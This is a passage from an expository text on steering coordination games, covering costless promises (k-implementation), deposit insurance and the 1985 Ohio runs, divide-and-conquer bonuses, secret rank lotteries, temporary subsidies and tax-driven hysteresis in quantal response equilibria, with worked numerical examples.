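Players may also trigger payments on purpose, so the steerer has good reason to keep its promises small even if it expects never to pay. Monderer and Tennenholtz mention such collusion as an open problem. In their example, with promises of 10, the two users could agree to share the fast provider and collect 16 between them, while the target gives them only 10. The steerer can prevent this by promising slightly more than 1 to the first user and 4 to the second. These promises are enough to make the target actions dominant, and the pair then gets less by sharing either provider than by playing the target.

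Rival steerers are another open problem. Suppose a seller of hare traps promises 1.1 to anyone who hunts Hare while the other hunts Stag. Alone, this promise would make Hare dominant and would never have to be paid. But if the first steerer's promise of 3.1 also stands, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. One hunts Stag, the other hunts Hare, and both steerers have to pay.

### Seeing and being believed

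The steerer must see what each player did to tell whose claim is valid. It must also know which action it wants from each player, which is harder when players have private information. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example with two situations that only the players can tell apart. In the first, the steerer has to add at least 7 more to one action than to the other to make it dominant. In the second, it has to add at least 1 more to the other action. Because the steerer must make the same promises in both situations, it can't meet both requirements, however much it offers. If the target requires players to randomise, the steerer has to make the random choice itself and tell each player what to do, because it can't see how players randomise on their own.

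The players must also believe that the steerer would pay. If they see only an even chance of payment, the promise is worth half as much to them, as with a flat subsidy, and a promise of 3 lowers the threshold for Stag only to 60%. Here, though, doubling the promise would make Stag dominant again at no extra cost, provided the players trust the larger promise as much. They may well trust it less, because a larger promise is harder to honour. Contracts are one way to gain trust. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) extends the theorem to transport operators who choose from a continuous range of strategies, and notes that cities already make commitments of this kind in performance-based contracts with transit companies.

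If the steerer's funds are limited, the problem that the promise was meant to solve can return. Suppose the steerer promises 3.1 to each of 100 hunters for playing Stag, but has only 31 to spend per round and divides it equally among the claimants if it falls short. The first few hunters who switch to Stag are paid in full, but as more switch, each receives less. Switching stops once about 12% play Stag, because Hare is again the better action when between about 12% and 63% do. The steerer then spends its whole fund every round without getting more hunters to switch. If it had 57 per round, hunters would keep switching, even though the steerer could not pay all 100 in full.

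### Deposit insurance

Deposit insurance is the best-known promise of this kind. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) models a bank whose depositors can withdraw at any time, although its investments make a profit only if held to the end. Suppose 100 depositors put in 1 each. The investments return 2 per unit if held to the end and 1 if the bank sells early. Anyone who withdraws early gets 1.2, and 25 depositors will need their money early.

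If only those 25 withdraw, the bank sells 30 units to pay them, the other 70 grow to 140, and each of the 75 patient depositors gets 1.87, so waiting is their best reply. But if everyone withdraws, the bank runs out after paying 83 of them, and anyone who waited gets nothing. A run is therefore a second equilibrium, even at a sound bank. With these numbers, a patient depositor does better to withdraw if they expect more than two thirds of all depositors to do so.

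In Diamond and Dybvig's scheme, the government guarantees deposits and can tax people who have already withdrawn. If everyone ran, the tax would leave each of them with 1, while a patient depositor who waited would get 2. Waiting is therefore better for patient depositors whatever the others do, so they don't run. If the number of people who need money early is known in advance, the government never has to collect the tax. The power to tax makes the guarantee credible, but Monderer and Tennenholtz don't give their steerer this power. Diamond and Dybvig argue that a private insurer, which can't tax anyone, has to hold reserves instead.

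Deposit insurance failed to prevent runs in Ohio in 1985 because the insurer's reserves looked too small. A private fund with about $130 million insured Home State Savings Bank and 70 other savings institutions. In March a securities dealer that Home State did business with collapsed. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland (1986) put Home State's potential losses at about $145 million, more than its capital and the insurance fund combined. Depositors withdrew about $100 million in two days, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland (1985), and Home State closed. The other institutions were mostly small and conservatively managed (Watro, 1988, *How Are the Ex-ODGF Thrifts Doing?*), but they shared Home State's insurer, and withdrawals grew until the governor closed all 70 on March 15.

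Depositors had some doubts about federally insured institutions too. Cooperman, Lee and Wolfe (1992) found that federally insured banks and savings institutions in Ohio had to pay unusually high interest on six-month deposits for about seven weeks, and that the riskier ones had to pay more.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC) fund is also small compared with the deposits it covers. It held $161.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (ABA Banking Journal, 2026), which the FDIC puts at 1.48% of insured deposits, so it could not pay every insured depositor at once. If Diamond and Dybvig are right, depositors stay calm because a government with the power to tax backs the fund.

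Ohio also shows a limit of the theory. A guarantee that prevents runs costs nothing if runs are the only source of losses, but Home State lost money through a bad business partner, so the guarantee became expensive. Insurance can make such losses more likely if it leads bank managers to take more risk, which is why Diamond and Dybvig expect it to come with regulation.

Laboratory experiments support the view that partial guarantees work badly. In *Experimental evidence on bank runs under partial deposit insurance*, the insurance fund could not cover all deposits, so each depositor's coverage depended on how many others withdrew, and runs were frequent. Peia and Vranceanu (2019), in *Experimental Evidence on Bank Runs with Uncertain Deposit Coverage*, found that uncertainty about coverage had a negligible effect alone but produced many runs when coverage also depended on other people's withdrawals.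 Barreda-Tarrazona, Grimalda and Teglio (2024) found that a stability fund reduced bank defaults only when its coverage was high.

### Whether people play dominant actions

Even a fully credible promise fails if players don't notice that it has made one action dominant. Van Huyck and colleagues collected some direct evidence on this when they removed the cost of effort from their game, which made 7 the dominant choice. Most students chose 7 at once, and most of the others learned to within five rounds, but a steerer should still expect to pay some claims.

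*Preventing (panic) bank runs*, by Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-Garcia, reports an experiment in which depositors could withdraw, leave their money in the bank, or move it to a priority account that paid less but was safe in a run. For anyone who didn't need cash, the priority account dominated withdrawing. Depositors who saw this and expected the others to see it too should have left their money where it was, so in theory there would be no runs. The new account reduced runs, including the panics that start when depositors see others withdraw, but did not eliminate them. This approach also requires more of people than k-implementation does, because leaving money in the bank is the best choice only if the others reason correctly.

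### Several acceptable outcomes

A steerer may be willing to accept any outcome in a set. It then needs promises that leave only acceptable outcomes undominated, and its cost is the most it might have to pay in any remaining outcome. This can cost much less than steering players to one particular outcome. Eidenbenz and colleagues give a game in which steering players to any single one of four acceptable outcomes costs 11, but allowing all four costs 2.

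A smaller game shows the saving. Suppose two players each choose A, B or C, and the steerer wants to keep both away from C. If both choose C, they get 20 each. If only one does, both get 0. If neither does, the first player wins 10 when their choices match and the second wins 10 when they don't. Holding the players to any single outcome made up of A and B costs the steerer 10, because the loser would otherwise switch. But the steerer can promise 21 to anyone who plays A or B against C. C is then dominated for both players, and the steerer pays nothing as long as neither plays it.

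*Game Implementation* (Chen, Layegh Khavidaki and colleagues, 2023) gives the general condition for a set to be free when the set consists of a list of acceptable actions for each player. For each unacceptable action, the player must have an acceptable one that does at least as well whenever the other players choose acceptable actions. If each list contains just one action, this condition is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

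Finding the cheapest promises for a set is much harder than applying the price formula. For every unacceptable action, the steerer must choose which acceptable action will dominate it. If a player has 10 acceptable and 20 unacceptable actions, there are 10²⁰ ways to do this. The best choice for one player also depends on which actions remain for the others.

Monderer and Tennenholtz stated that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast general method for solving it would also solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known. Their proof turned any logical formula into a game in which the steerer was supposed to be able to succeed at a cost of 2 exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfied the formula. Eidenbenz and colleagues found that the steerer could also succeed at that cost when no assignment did, so the proof failed, and they could not repair it. They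 also found an error in Monderer and Tennenholtz's fast algorithm for the "exact" version of the problem, in which every acceptable action must remain undominated. In one game, the algorithm returned a cost of 5 when 3 was enough.

Deng, Tang and Zheng (2016) proved in *Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation* that the problem is hard with six players. Their proof for two players needed a broader notion of dominance, in which a random mixture of actions can dominate another action. Chen and colleagues showed that the two-player case is hard under the original definition, even when the steerer can't spend anything.

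The proof starts from a covering puzzle known to be NP-hard. The task is to pick from a collection of three-item sets so that each item is covered exactly once, where every item appears in exactly three sets. In the corresponding game, each player has an unacceptable action for every item and an acceptable action for every pairing of an item with a set that contains it. To eliminate an item's unacceptable action for free, the steerer must leave the other player only one of that item's three pairings, which amounts to choosing a set for the item. The payoffs ensure that a set chosen for one of its items is also chosen for the other two. They also make the second player want to stay one item ahead of the first, so the steerer can't confine play to a few convenient items. Free promises therefore exist exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

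Chen and colleagues proved that the exact version is hard for two players as well. The general problem is also hard in networks where each player has two actions and is affected by only three others. Deng and colleagues called the problem NP-complete, but that also requires that a proposed solution be quick to check, which is still an open question. The full version of the later paper, *Game Implementation* (2022), points out that promised payments can be arbitrary real numbers, and nobody has shown that a short description of them always exists.

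These results matter less for coordination games than for games in general. If at least one acceptable outcome is an equilibrium in which no player randomises, the steerer can target it without paying anything and skip the search.

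## Paying players unequally so that each has reason to join

Promising to insure stag hunters against hunting alone costs nothing, but many steerers can't make that promise because it requires them to see what both hunters did and let one hunter's payment depend on the other's action. A government that subsidises a technical standard usually deals with each firm separately, and a team's manager may see only whether the project succeeded. These steerers have to pay for cooperation, and the cheapest way is often to pay identical players different amounts.

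### Divide and conquer

Paying each stag hunter a flat subsidy of 3.1 costs 6.2 per round, and half of that is unnecessary. If only one hunter gets the 3.1, that hunter will choose Stag whatever the other does. The other hunter can work this out and will then prefer Stag without any payment.

This method is called divide and conquer. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) studied it in a general setting where one principal contracts separately with any number of agents. The steerer puts the players in an order. It pays the first enough to join even if nobody else does, the second enough to join if only the first does, and so on. The payments get smaller down the list because each player can count on more of the others joining than the player before could.

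With 100 hunters who meet at random, the first needs a payment of 3 to choose Stag. The second has a 1 in 99 chance of meeting the first, so Stag earns him 4/99 on average and a payment of 2.96 is enough. The 75th needs about 0.01, and the last 25 need nothing. The total is about 113 per round, compared with 300 for paying everyone 3.

The payments are meant to make the target the only equilibrium, which is called unique implementation, so that success doesn't depend on players expecting the others to join. Halac (2024), in *Contracting for Coordination*, sets out the general result for games in which joining becomes more attractive as others join. For any ranking of the players, payments slightly above the ones just described make joining the only equilibrium. No other scheme that does so is cheaper than the one based on the best ranking.

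Divide and conquer also works on players who learn instead of reasoning, at least when each has only two actions. A no-regret learner with a dominant action ends up taking it in nearly every round. Once the first player does that, joining is the better action for the second player in nearly every round, so the second player's regret would grow if they continued to stay out. The same then holds for the third player.

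### A team of three

*Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2004) gives the best-known version, in which the steerer is a firm that can't see who worked and can pay only when the whole project succeeds. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each have one task, and working costs each of them 1. Anyone who works always completes their task, and anyone who shirks completes it half the time. The project succeeds only if all three tasks get done, so its chance of success is 1/8 if nobody works, 1/4 if one does, 1/2 if two do, and 1 if all three do.

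A bonus is worth working for if the bonus times the increase in the chance of success is more than 1.

| Others who work | Success if this worker shirks | Success if this worker works | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 8 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |

The obvious scheme offers each worker slightly more than 2, for a total of just over 6. If all three expect the others to work, they all work. But if they expect the others to shirk, working raises the chance of success by only 1/8, so the expected gain in pay is about a quarter of what would justify the effort. Everybody shirking is therefore also an equilibrium.

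The firm can rule it out by offering Ana slightly more than 8, Ben slightly more than 4 and Cleo slightly more than 2, for a total of just over 14. Ana then works whatever the others do. Ben knows this, so he works whatever Cleo does. Cleo works because both of the others do.

No cheaper set of bonuses guarantees full effort. The bonuses must rule out every equilibrium in which someone doesn't work. To rule out the one where nobody works, some worker, say Ana, must want to work alone, which takes a bonus above 8. Ana working alone mustn't be an equilibrium either, and since Ana is content to work, one of the other two must want to join, which takes a bonus above 4. By the same reasoning, the third worker needs more than 2. Equal bonuses would all have to be above 8, since one worker must be willing to work alone, so they would cost more than 24 in total.

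Since the project always succeeds when all three work, the firm pays these bonuses in full. They also affect which projects it will start. If success is worth V to the firm, full effort adds 7V/8, because the project still succeeds one time in eight with no bonuses.

| Bonuses, each slightly above | Total | Only equilibrium? | Worth paying if V is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 6 | No | 6.9, provided everybody works |
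| 8, 4, 2 | 14 | Yes | 16 |
| 8, 8, 8 | 24 | Yes | 27.4 |

A cautious firm would turn down a project worth 12, even though the project would be profitable if the workers trusted one another. It would take on a project worth 20 only if it were allowed to pay the workers unequally. Segal found more generally that when agents are more eager to trade the more others trade, they trade less if the principal can't choose among equilibria or must offer everyone the same contracts.

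These bonuses leave workers almost indifferent, so the firm should add a margin for workers who doubt one another. If Ben thinks there is a 10% chance that Ana will shirk, he needs 4.21 instead of 4. If Cleo has the same doubt about each of the others separately, she needs 2.22 instead of 2. Ana doesn't need to trust anyone, so she needs no margin. Covering these doubts raises the total only from 14 to 14.43, and the scheme no longer depends on perfect confidence.

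### When equal pay is enough

Unequal pay is cheapest here because each additional worker adds more to the chance of success than the one before. Winter shows that the cheapest scheme pays every worker a different amount exactly when the project has this property, called increasing returns to scale. If the chances of success with zero, one, two and three workers working were instead 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, each worker would add 1/4 whatever the others did. A bonus slightly above 4 would then make working dominant for all three, and the firm would gain nothing by paying them unequally.

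A firm may be able to avoid unequal pay by reorganising the work. Hatakeyama (2025), in *Incentives and discrimination*, gives the example of two consultants who must produce an analysis and a report. If one does the analysis and the other writes the report, the project fails unless both work, so no bonus for success can make either of them willing to work alone. If they split each task equally, the project has a 50% chance of success when one works and is certain to succeed when both do. With an effort cost of 1, a bonus slightly above 2 for each then guarantees that both work.

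Hatakeyama proves that a firm free to choose among a wide range of technologies would choose one in which workers can join one by one and each adds the same amount to the chance of success, and would then pay them equally. For three workers, each with a cost of 1, the bonuses are 3 each, or 9 in total. The firm chooses equal increases because each bonus is the reciprocal of what the worker adds, and for a given overall increase in the chance of success, the sum of the reciprocals is smallest when the increases are equal. Many firms can't divide work so freely, since a surgeon and an anaesthetist, for example, can't each do half of the other's job.

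Letting the workers talk may also help. In a 2024 lecture, Winter considers workers who can change their actions together. If Ana, Ben and Cleo each have a bonus slightly above 2 and all are shirking, each expects about 0.25. If they all agreed to work, each would expect slightly more than 1, and nobody would want to break the agreement. Equal bonuses totaling slightly more than 6 are then enough. A firm that relies on this assumes its workers will reach such an agreement, whereas the bonuses of 8, 4 and 2 work even if they never speak.

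### Keeping the ranks secret

A firm can also return to equal pay by keeping workers from knowing who comes first. In *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020) show that private offers are both fairer and cheaper.

A team of two, Ana and Ben, succeeds with probability 1/4 if neither works, 1/2 if one works and 1 if both work. Open divide and conquer pays one worker 4 and the other 2, for a total of 6. The firm could instead toss a coin and privately offer Ana either 4 or 2. Ben knows about the coin toss but not its result. With a bonus of 4, Ana works whatever Ben does, so Ben knows she works with probability at least 1/2. His work then raises the chance of success by at least 3/8 on average, so a bonus of 2.67 is enough to make him work. Since Ben works, Ana works even when she is offered only 2. The expected total falls to 5.67.

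The firm does even better if both workers are unsure of their rank. It secretly picks a number from 1 to 100 and makes one worker, at random, the leader. The leader is assigned that number and the follower is assigned the next one up. Each worker learns their own number but not who leads. A worker with number 1 gets 4 and works regardless of what the other does. A worker with number 2 gets 2.67 and also works, because there is an even chance that the other worker has number 1. This makes 2.67 enough for number 3, and so on up to number 101, who is certainly the follower and needs only 2. Both workers nearly always get 2.67, and the expected total is about 5.34.

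For the team of three, the same method pays each worker about 3.43, or 10.3 in total, compared with 14 for the open scheme. The total is lower because, as a worker becomes more confident in the others, the bonus they need falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Making the most pessimistic worker a little more confident therefore cuts their bonus by more than making a confident worker less sure raises theirs.

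Few real players reason through as many steps as this scheme requires. A worker with number 60 has reason to work only because a 59 would, and a 59 only because a 58 would, all the way down to 1. The coin toss needs just two steps beyond Ana's high offer and achieves half of the possible saving, so it may be the better choice in practice.

The offers must also stay secret. Halac and colleagues show that if workers can prove to one another what they were offered, the firm can do no better than with open contracts. They suggest this is one reason many employers forbid staff to discuss pay.

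The firm must also be unable to change its offers in secret. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide and conquer can't arise in equilibrium when offers are private and agents hold "passive" beliefs, meaning that an agent who gets an unexpected offer still thinks the others got the expected ones. In the team of three, suppose everyone expects the firm to offer 8, 4 and 2, but the firm secretly offers Ana 2.1 instead. She would still expect Ben and Cleo to work, and 2.1 is enough for a worker who expects that. The firm would therefore always cut the high bonus, and workers who foresee this can't treat that bonus as a guarantee of anyone's effort. In the scheme of Halac and colleagues, the firm avoids this problem by committing in advance to the lottery that produces the offers. A steerer who uses private offers must make that commitment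 believable, for example by having an outsider run the draw.

### Whom to pay first

Every order of players costs the same when they are identical, but even slight differences between them make the order matter. In Winter's lecture, three workers have effort costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, and the cheapest bonuses are 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004. The worker with the lowest effort cost comes first, so that the largest multiple applies to the smallest cost. Workers whose effort costs differ by only 0.002% can therefore receive bonuses that differ fourfold, and the worker with the highest effort cost receives the least.

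Halac describes a similar case with investors. A firm needs capital for a project that succeeds with probability x/3 if it raises x units. One investor has 1 unit, the other has 2, and both could earn 10% on a safe asset instead. To persuade the larger investor to invest even if the smaller one does not, the firm must offer 15% on success, because 2 units give the project a 2/3 chance. The smaller investor then accepts 10%, and the firm pays total returns of 0.4 units. In the reverse order, the smaller investor would need 30% and the total would be 0.5. The cheapest scheme therefore gives the richer investor the higher return.

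*Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan, 2025) gives a rule for ordering players in a much wider class of games, called weighted potential games. Each of these games has a single function of everyone's actions, called the potential. When a player changes action, the change in that player's payoff equals the change in the potential multiplied by the player's weight, a fixed positive number. The cheapest order runs from the player with the lowest weight to the player with the highest.

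In a network where players benefit from their neighbours' participation, a player's weight is the value they place on others' participation divided by the importance of their own participation to others. Suppose a department store and a small shop are considering opening in a new shopping centre, where each would lose 10 by opening alone. The store values the other's presence at 1 and has an importance of 4, so its weight is 1/4. The shop values the other's presence at 2 and has an importance of 1, so its weight is 2. If both open, the store gains 1 × 1 = 1 and the shop gains 2 × 4 = 8. The store should come first because it has the lower weight. It is then paid 10 and the shop 2, for a total of 12. In the reverse order, the shop would be paid 10 and the store 9, for a total of 19.

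The rule follows from comparing linked pairs. For each pair, the steerer saves whatever the later player gains from the earlier one's presence. Putting i after j saves i's valuation times j's importance. This is more than the reverse order saves exactly when i has the higher ratio of valuation to importance. Ranking everyone by that ratio, from lowest to highest, therefore gets the larger saving from every pair at once. This explains Chan's surprising result that a player's position in the network doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose a central player has four neighbours, each link is worth 1 to both ends, and joining costs each player 5. Paying the central player first costs 5 + 4 × 4 = 21, and paying that player last costs 4 × 5 + 1 = 21.

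Chan also proves that divide and conquer remains optimal for steerers who don't expect the worst equilibrium, as long as they are at least as pessimistic as one who expects players to choose the equilibrium with the highest potential. In games with two players and two actions, that is the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the stag hunt, if the potential is normalized to 0 when both hunt Hare, it is −3 when one hunts Stag and −2 when both do. A steerer who expects the risk-dominant outcome must raise the potential of joint stag hunting by 2, for instance by paying each hunter 1. Divide and conquer has the same net cost of 2 if the steerer may also charge players, because it pays one hunter 3 and can charge the other 1 for joining a hunt that is now certain to succeed.

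The two schemes cost the same, but only divide and conquer makes Stag the sole equilibrium. If the steerer can't charge any player, achieving this costs 3 instead of 2.

### The fairness objection

Divide and conquer pays identical people differently for the same work, and many people would call that unfair. Under open contracts and increasing returns, however, the firm needs this inequality to make the guarantee affordable.

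Although Cleo is paid the least, the unequal scheme gives her the same 2 as the cheapest equal scheme and removes the risk that everybody shirks. She and Ben would both prefer equal bonuses of 8, but a firm whose project is worth less than 27.4 wouldn't offer them.

The choice of who comes first is harder to defend. In these papers, "discrimination" means only unequal pay for equals, without any prejudice by the employer. But every ordering of identical workers costs 14, so an employer could always put men before women without losing money, and competition from unprejudiced firms wouldn't drive that employer out. Drawing the order at random in public would prevent this at no extra cost. Each worker's expected pay would be 4.67, and everyone would know the result before deciding whether to work. On repeated projects, the workers could take turns being first.

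Halac and colleagues find that when workers are identical, the firm's cheapest incentive scheme is discriminatory only if contracts must be public. They conclude that either laws requiring employers to disclose pay may be counterproductive against discrimination, or real discrimination has causes other than the search for cheap incentives. The second possibility seems at least as likely, and disclosure can help against employers who discriminate out of prejudice.

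Equal pay, openness and low cost may be compatible. In Yuan's (2026) *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting*, each worker publicly chooses the message "collaborate" or "monopolize", and the combination of messages determines the bonuses. Full effort is the only outcome left after players repeatedly discard weakly dominated strategies, and the firm pays equal bonuses at the lowest possible cost. But the mechanism adds a stage to the game, so an employer can use it but a steerer who can only change payments cannot. It also relies on players following several steps of elimination.

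### What people do with unequal bonuses

The theory assumes that workers care only about their own pay. Goerg, Kube and Zultan (2010), in *Treating Equals Unequally*, tested equal and unequal rewards in laboratory teams. Unequal rewards could raise output by helping the team coordinate, but the effect depended strongly on how the workers' efforts combined. This partly supports Winter's account, in which the way efforts combine is decisive.

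In a more recent experiment, *Comparing Subsidies to Solve Coordination Failure*, Heijmans and Suetens (2025) compared divide-and-conquer subsidies with subsidies that make the efficient equilibrium risk-dominant. The cheapest policies of both kinds cost the same and differed only in who received the money. The risk-dominance subsidies produced more coordination for the same spending, or the same coordination for less, even though divide and conquer should do better in theory because it makes the efficient equilibrium the only one. One possible reason is that divide and conquer gives some players little or nothing and relies on them to infer what the well-paid players will do, while a risk-dominance subsidy can give everybody a direct reason to join.

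Winter notes that guaranteeing effort is cheaper when team members act in turn and can see what earlier workers did. Suppose Ana moves first, then Ben, then Cleo. With a bonus slightly above 2, Cleo works only if both of the others have. If Ben shirks after Ana has worked, Cleo will shirk too and the chance of success will fall from 1 to 1/4. Ben knows this, so a bonus of 1.33 is enough for him. If Ana shirks, both of the others will, so she needs only 1.14. The bonuses total about 4.5 instead of 14.

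This arrangement works because later workers punish shirking, but a large bonus can lead them to work regardless. Klor, Kube and colleagues (2014), in *Can higher rewards lead to less effort?*, call the resulting drop in effort incentive reversal. In the earlier team of two, Ana moves first. If her bonus is 1.5 and Ben's is 3, Ben works only if she has. Ana gets 0.5 after her effort cost by working and 0.375 by shirking, so both work and the project always succeeds. If the bonuses rise to 1.8 and 5, Ben works whatever Ana does. Ana then gets 0.8 by working and 0.9 by shirking, so she shirks, and the chance of success falls to one half.

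Two experiments by Klor and colleagues support this prediction. The reversal occurs even among fully rational players who care only about money, so it doesn't depend on resentment or confusion. A steerer who raises one player's pay therefore has to check whether anyone else was working only to keep that player from stopping.

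## Changing incentives for a limited time

A firm that relies on unequal bonuses has to offer them on every project. But once nearly everyone hunts Stag, players no longer need a payment to keep hunting it. If players learn from experience, a steerer may therefore be able to pay only for a while. It pays enough to bring the threshold below the share of players who already take the target action, waits until that share passes the original threshold, and then stops paying.

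### A subsidy that ends

Suppose 20% of a large population hunt Stag. In each round a tenth of the players revise their choice and take the best reply to the current share. Left alone, the population ends up at Hare, because 20% is far below the threshold of 75%. A flat subsidy of 2.5 lowers the threshold to 12.5%, so everyone who revises now chooses Stag. The share of hare hunters shrinks by a tenth each round, and after t rounds the share of stag hunters is

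x = 1 − 0.8 × 0.9ᵗ.

This passes 75% in round 12. The steerer can then stop paying. Players who revise later will still choose Stag because it is now the best reply even without a subsidy.

| Last round with the subsidy | Share hunting Stag | Spent per player | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 65.6% | 9.7 | Share is below 20% again by round 20 |
| 11 | 74.9% | 15.1 | Share falls towards zero |
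| 12 | 77.4% | 17.1 | Share rises towards 100% |
| 16 | 85.2% | 25.3 | Share rises, with a margin for error |

A steerer who stops after round 8 has spent more than half the money for nothing. One who continues to round 12 spends about 17 per player, and each player eventually gains 1 per round by getting 4 instead of 3. In round 38, the players' cumulative gains since the subsidy ended first exceed what the steerer spent. A permanent subsidy of 2.5 would never pay for itself, because it costs more per round than the players gain.

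The subsidy also has to be large enough from the start. A subsidy of 2 lowers the threshold only to 25%, so the population still drifts to Hare, and the steerer spends 3.6 per player on a shrinking group of stag hunters. Slow learning also raises the cost. If only a twentieth of the players revise their choice each round, the share of players choosing Stag takes 23 rounds to pass 75%, and the cost rises to about 31 per player.

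A steerer who can observe the share of players hunting Stag, x, can save money by reducing the subsidy as x rises. To make Stag the best reply, the subsidy must exceed 3 − 4x, which is 2.2 when 20% hunt Stag but only 1 when half do. Paying just above this amount gets the population past 75% in the same 12 rounds for about 5 per player instead of 17. The risk is that players who are nearly indifferent may not bother to switch.

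These calculations assume that players look only at current payoffs. Players who look ahead may refuse to switch if they expect everyone to go back to Hare when the money stops. The steerer can reduce this worry by promising to pay until, say, 85% hunt Stag, instead of until a fixed date. Players then know that Stag will be the best reply when the subsidy ends, but the steerer no longer knows how long it will have to pay.

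### Prices that follow behaviour

The economist William Sandholm studied incentives that change with the players' behaviour. In his work on congestion pricing, a planner doesn't know what each driver wants but can see how many use each road. The planner charges drivers for the delay that one more driver on that road would cause the others, and updates the charge as traffic changes. As drivers gradually switch to options that are currently better for them, they also raise the total payoff of all drivers. With congestion, this leads to the efficient traffic pattern from any starting point.

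In the stag hunt, the same principle leads to a subsidy instead of a charge, because an extra stag hunter helps the others. If a share x of players already hunt Stag, one more raises the others' total earnings by 4x. Paying each stag hunter 4x raises the payoff from Stag to 8x and lowers the threshold from 75% to 37.5%.

That isn't enough for a population that starts at 20%. Under Sandholm's prices, players move in whatever direction raises their average payoff, which in this game is 3 − 3x + 4x². This average falls until x reaches 37.5% and then rises, so a population below that point moves back to Hare. The steerer would have to pay more than Sandholm's price until the share passed 37.5%, which would happen in round 3 if a tenth of players revised each round.

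Sandholm later showed that if players also make logit mistakes, such prices lead to the efficient outcome in the long run from any starting point. But leaving Hare would still take about 38 mistakes among 100 players, so a steerer could wait a very long time. A subsidy of 4x also becomes expensive as the share rises. A steerer who can tax could instead charge hare hunters 4x, which affects players' choices in the same way and collects nothing once everyone hunts Stag.

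### Making players noisier for a while

Another temporary method changes how carefully players choose. Under logit choice, players make more mistakes at higher temperatures. If the temperature rises far enough, their current equilibrium can disappear, and they drift to the one that remains. When the temperature falls again, they may stay near the new equilibrium. This dependence on past conditions is called hysteresis.

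A steerer can raise the temperature with a flat tax on everything a player earns. A tax at rate t leaves the player with (1 − t)u from a payoff of u, so the terms in the logit formula become

exp((1 − t)u / T) = exp(u / (T/(1 − t))).

The player therefore behaves like an untaxed player with temperature T/(1 − t). A 50% tax doubles the temperature, because it halves what the player loses by choosing badly. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (Wolpert, Harré and colleagues, 2012) uses this equivalence to show that imposing taxes gradually and then removing them can leave every player better off.

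*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* gives a worked example. Two players want to match. If both take their first action, the first player gets 10 and the second gets 2. If both take their second action, they get 5 and 4. If they fail to match, they get nothing. Let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second player, respectively, take their first action, and let T₁ and T₂ be their temperatures. In a quantal response equilibrium,

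x = 1 / (1 + exp((5 − 15y)/T₁)) and y = 1 / (1 + exp((4 − 6x)/T₂)).

The steerer keeps T₂ at 2 throughout and changes only T₁.

| Step | T₁ | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| First player made noisier | 5 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| First player's noise restored | 1 | 0.997 | 0.73 |

Both temperatures end where they started, but the players have moved from mostly taking their second actions to mostly taking their first. If both untaxed temperatures are 1, the steerer does this by keeping the second player's tax at 50% while taxing the first player at 80% and then removing that tax. It can then remove the second player's tax, and the players will stay near the new equilibrium.

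The steerer only has to raise T₁ above the critical temperature, beyond which there is a single quantal response equilibrium. When T₂ is 2, the critical temperature for T₁ is about 1.5, so a 35% tax on the first player would also have worked.

The second player's temperature, T₂, determines which equilibrium the players reach. When the first player chooses almost at random, the second takes its first action with probability 1/(1 + exp(1/T₂)). The first player prefers its own first action if that probability is above 1/3, which requires T₂ to be above about 1.44. If T₂ is lower, the second player follows its own preference more closely, and the same procedure leads both players back to their second actions. For the same reason, the steerer must restore the first player's temperature before lowering the second's.

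The total payoff rises in this example, but the second player's average payoff falls from about 3.3 to 1.5, while the first's rises from about 4.2 to 7.3. A steerer who wants the second player's consent would have to compensate that player.

### When noise leads to the wrong equilibrium

In the stag hunt, temporarily raising the temperature for both players leads them to Hare. Hare is the better reply to a player who chooses at random, so both players favour it as their choices become less random.

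Giving the players different temperatures doesn't help, because no combination of temperatures removes the Hare equilibrium, and players who start there never leave. Even if the steerer makes one hunter choose completely at random, the other still prefers Hare.

*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* proves a general result for games in which two players have two actions each and both want to match. The result requires one of the two equilibria without randomising to have the highest total payoff of the four outcomes. A steerer who controls both temperatures can then move the players to this target equilibrium, unless each player loses at least as much by straying from the other equilibrium as by straying from the target. The stag hunt falls under this exception because each hunter loses 3 by straying from Hare and only 1 by straying from Stag. The method works in the worked example because the first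 player loses 10 by straying from the target and only 5 by straying from the other equilibrium.

Hysteresis can therefore do harm in a stag hunt. Suppose both hunters have a temperature of 0.25 and hunt Stag about 97% of the time. A flat tax of 11% on both, perhaps introduced only to raise revenue, lifts the temperature to 0.281, just above the level at which the Stag equilibrium disappears. The hunters then drift to Hare and stay there even after the tax is repealed.

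Wolpert and colleagues also warn that if players are close to a point where their equilibrium disappears, a small disturbance can push them to a worse equilibrium, and they may stay there after conditions return to normal. They suggest that a society may do well to avoid such points even if this lowers total payoffs.

The method also takes time, because Wolpert and colleagues assume that taxes change slowly enough for players to always move to the nearest equilibrium. In their battle of the sexes game, one player gains throughout, while the other loses at first and gains only later. The second player might demand a subsidy in the meantime, which the steerer could finance with a bond that both players repay at the end. When Wolpert and colleagues reversed the sign of every payoff, they found routes on which each small change in tax rates helps both players. But they measure these gains before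 tax, so players would notice them along the way only if the steerer returned the revenue.

They also compared three ways of choosing the route. Letting each player adjust their own tax rate always did worst. Having the players bargain over each step did best when near-term payoffs mattered most, and otherwise a regulator who maximised the total payoff did best.

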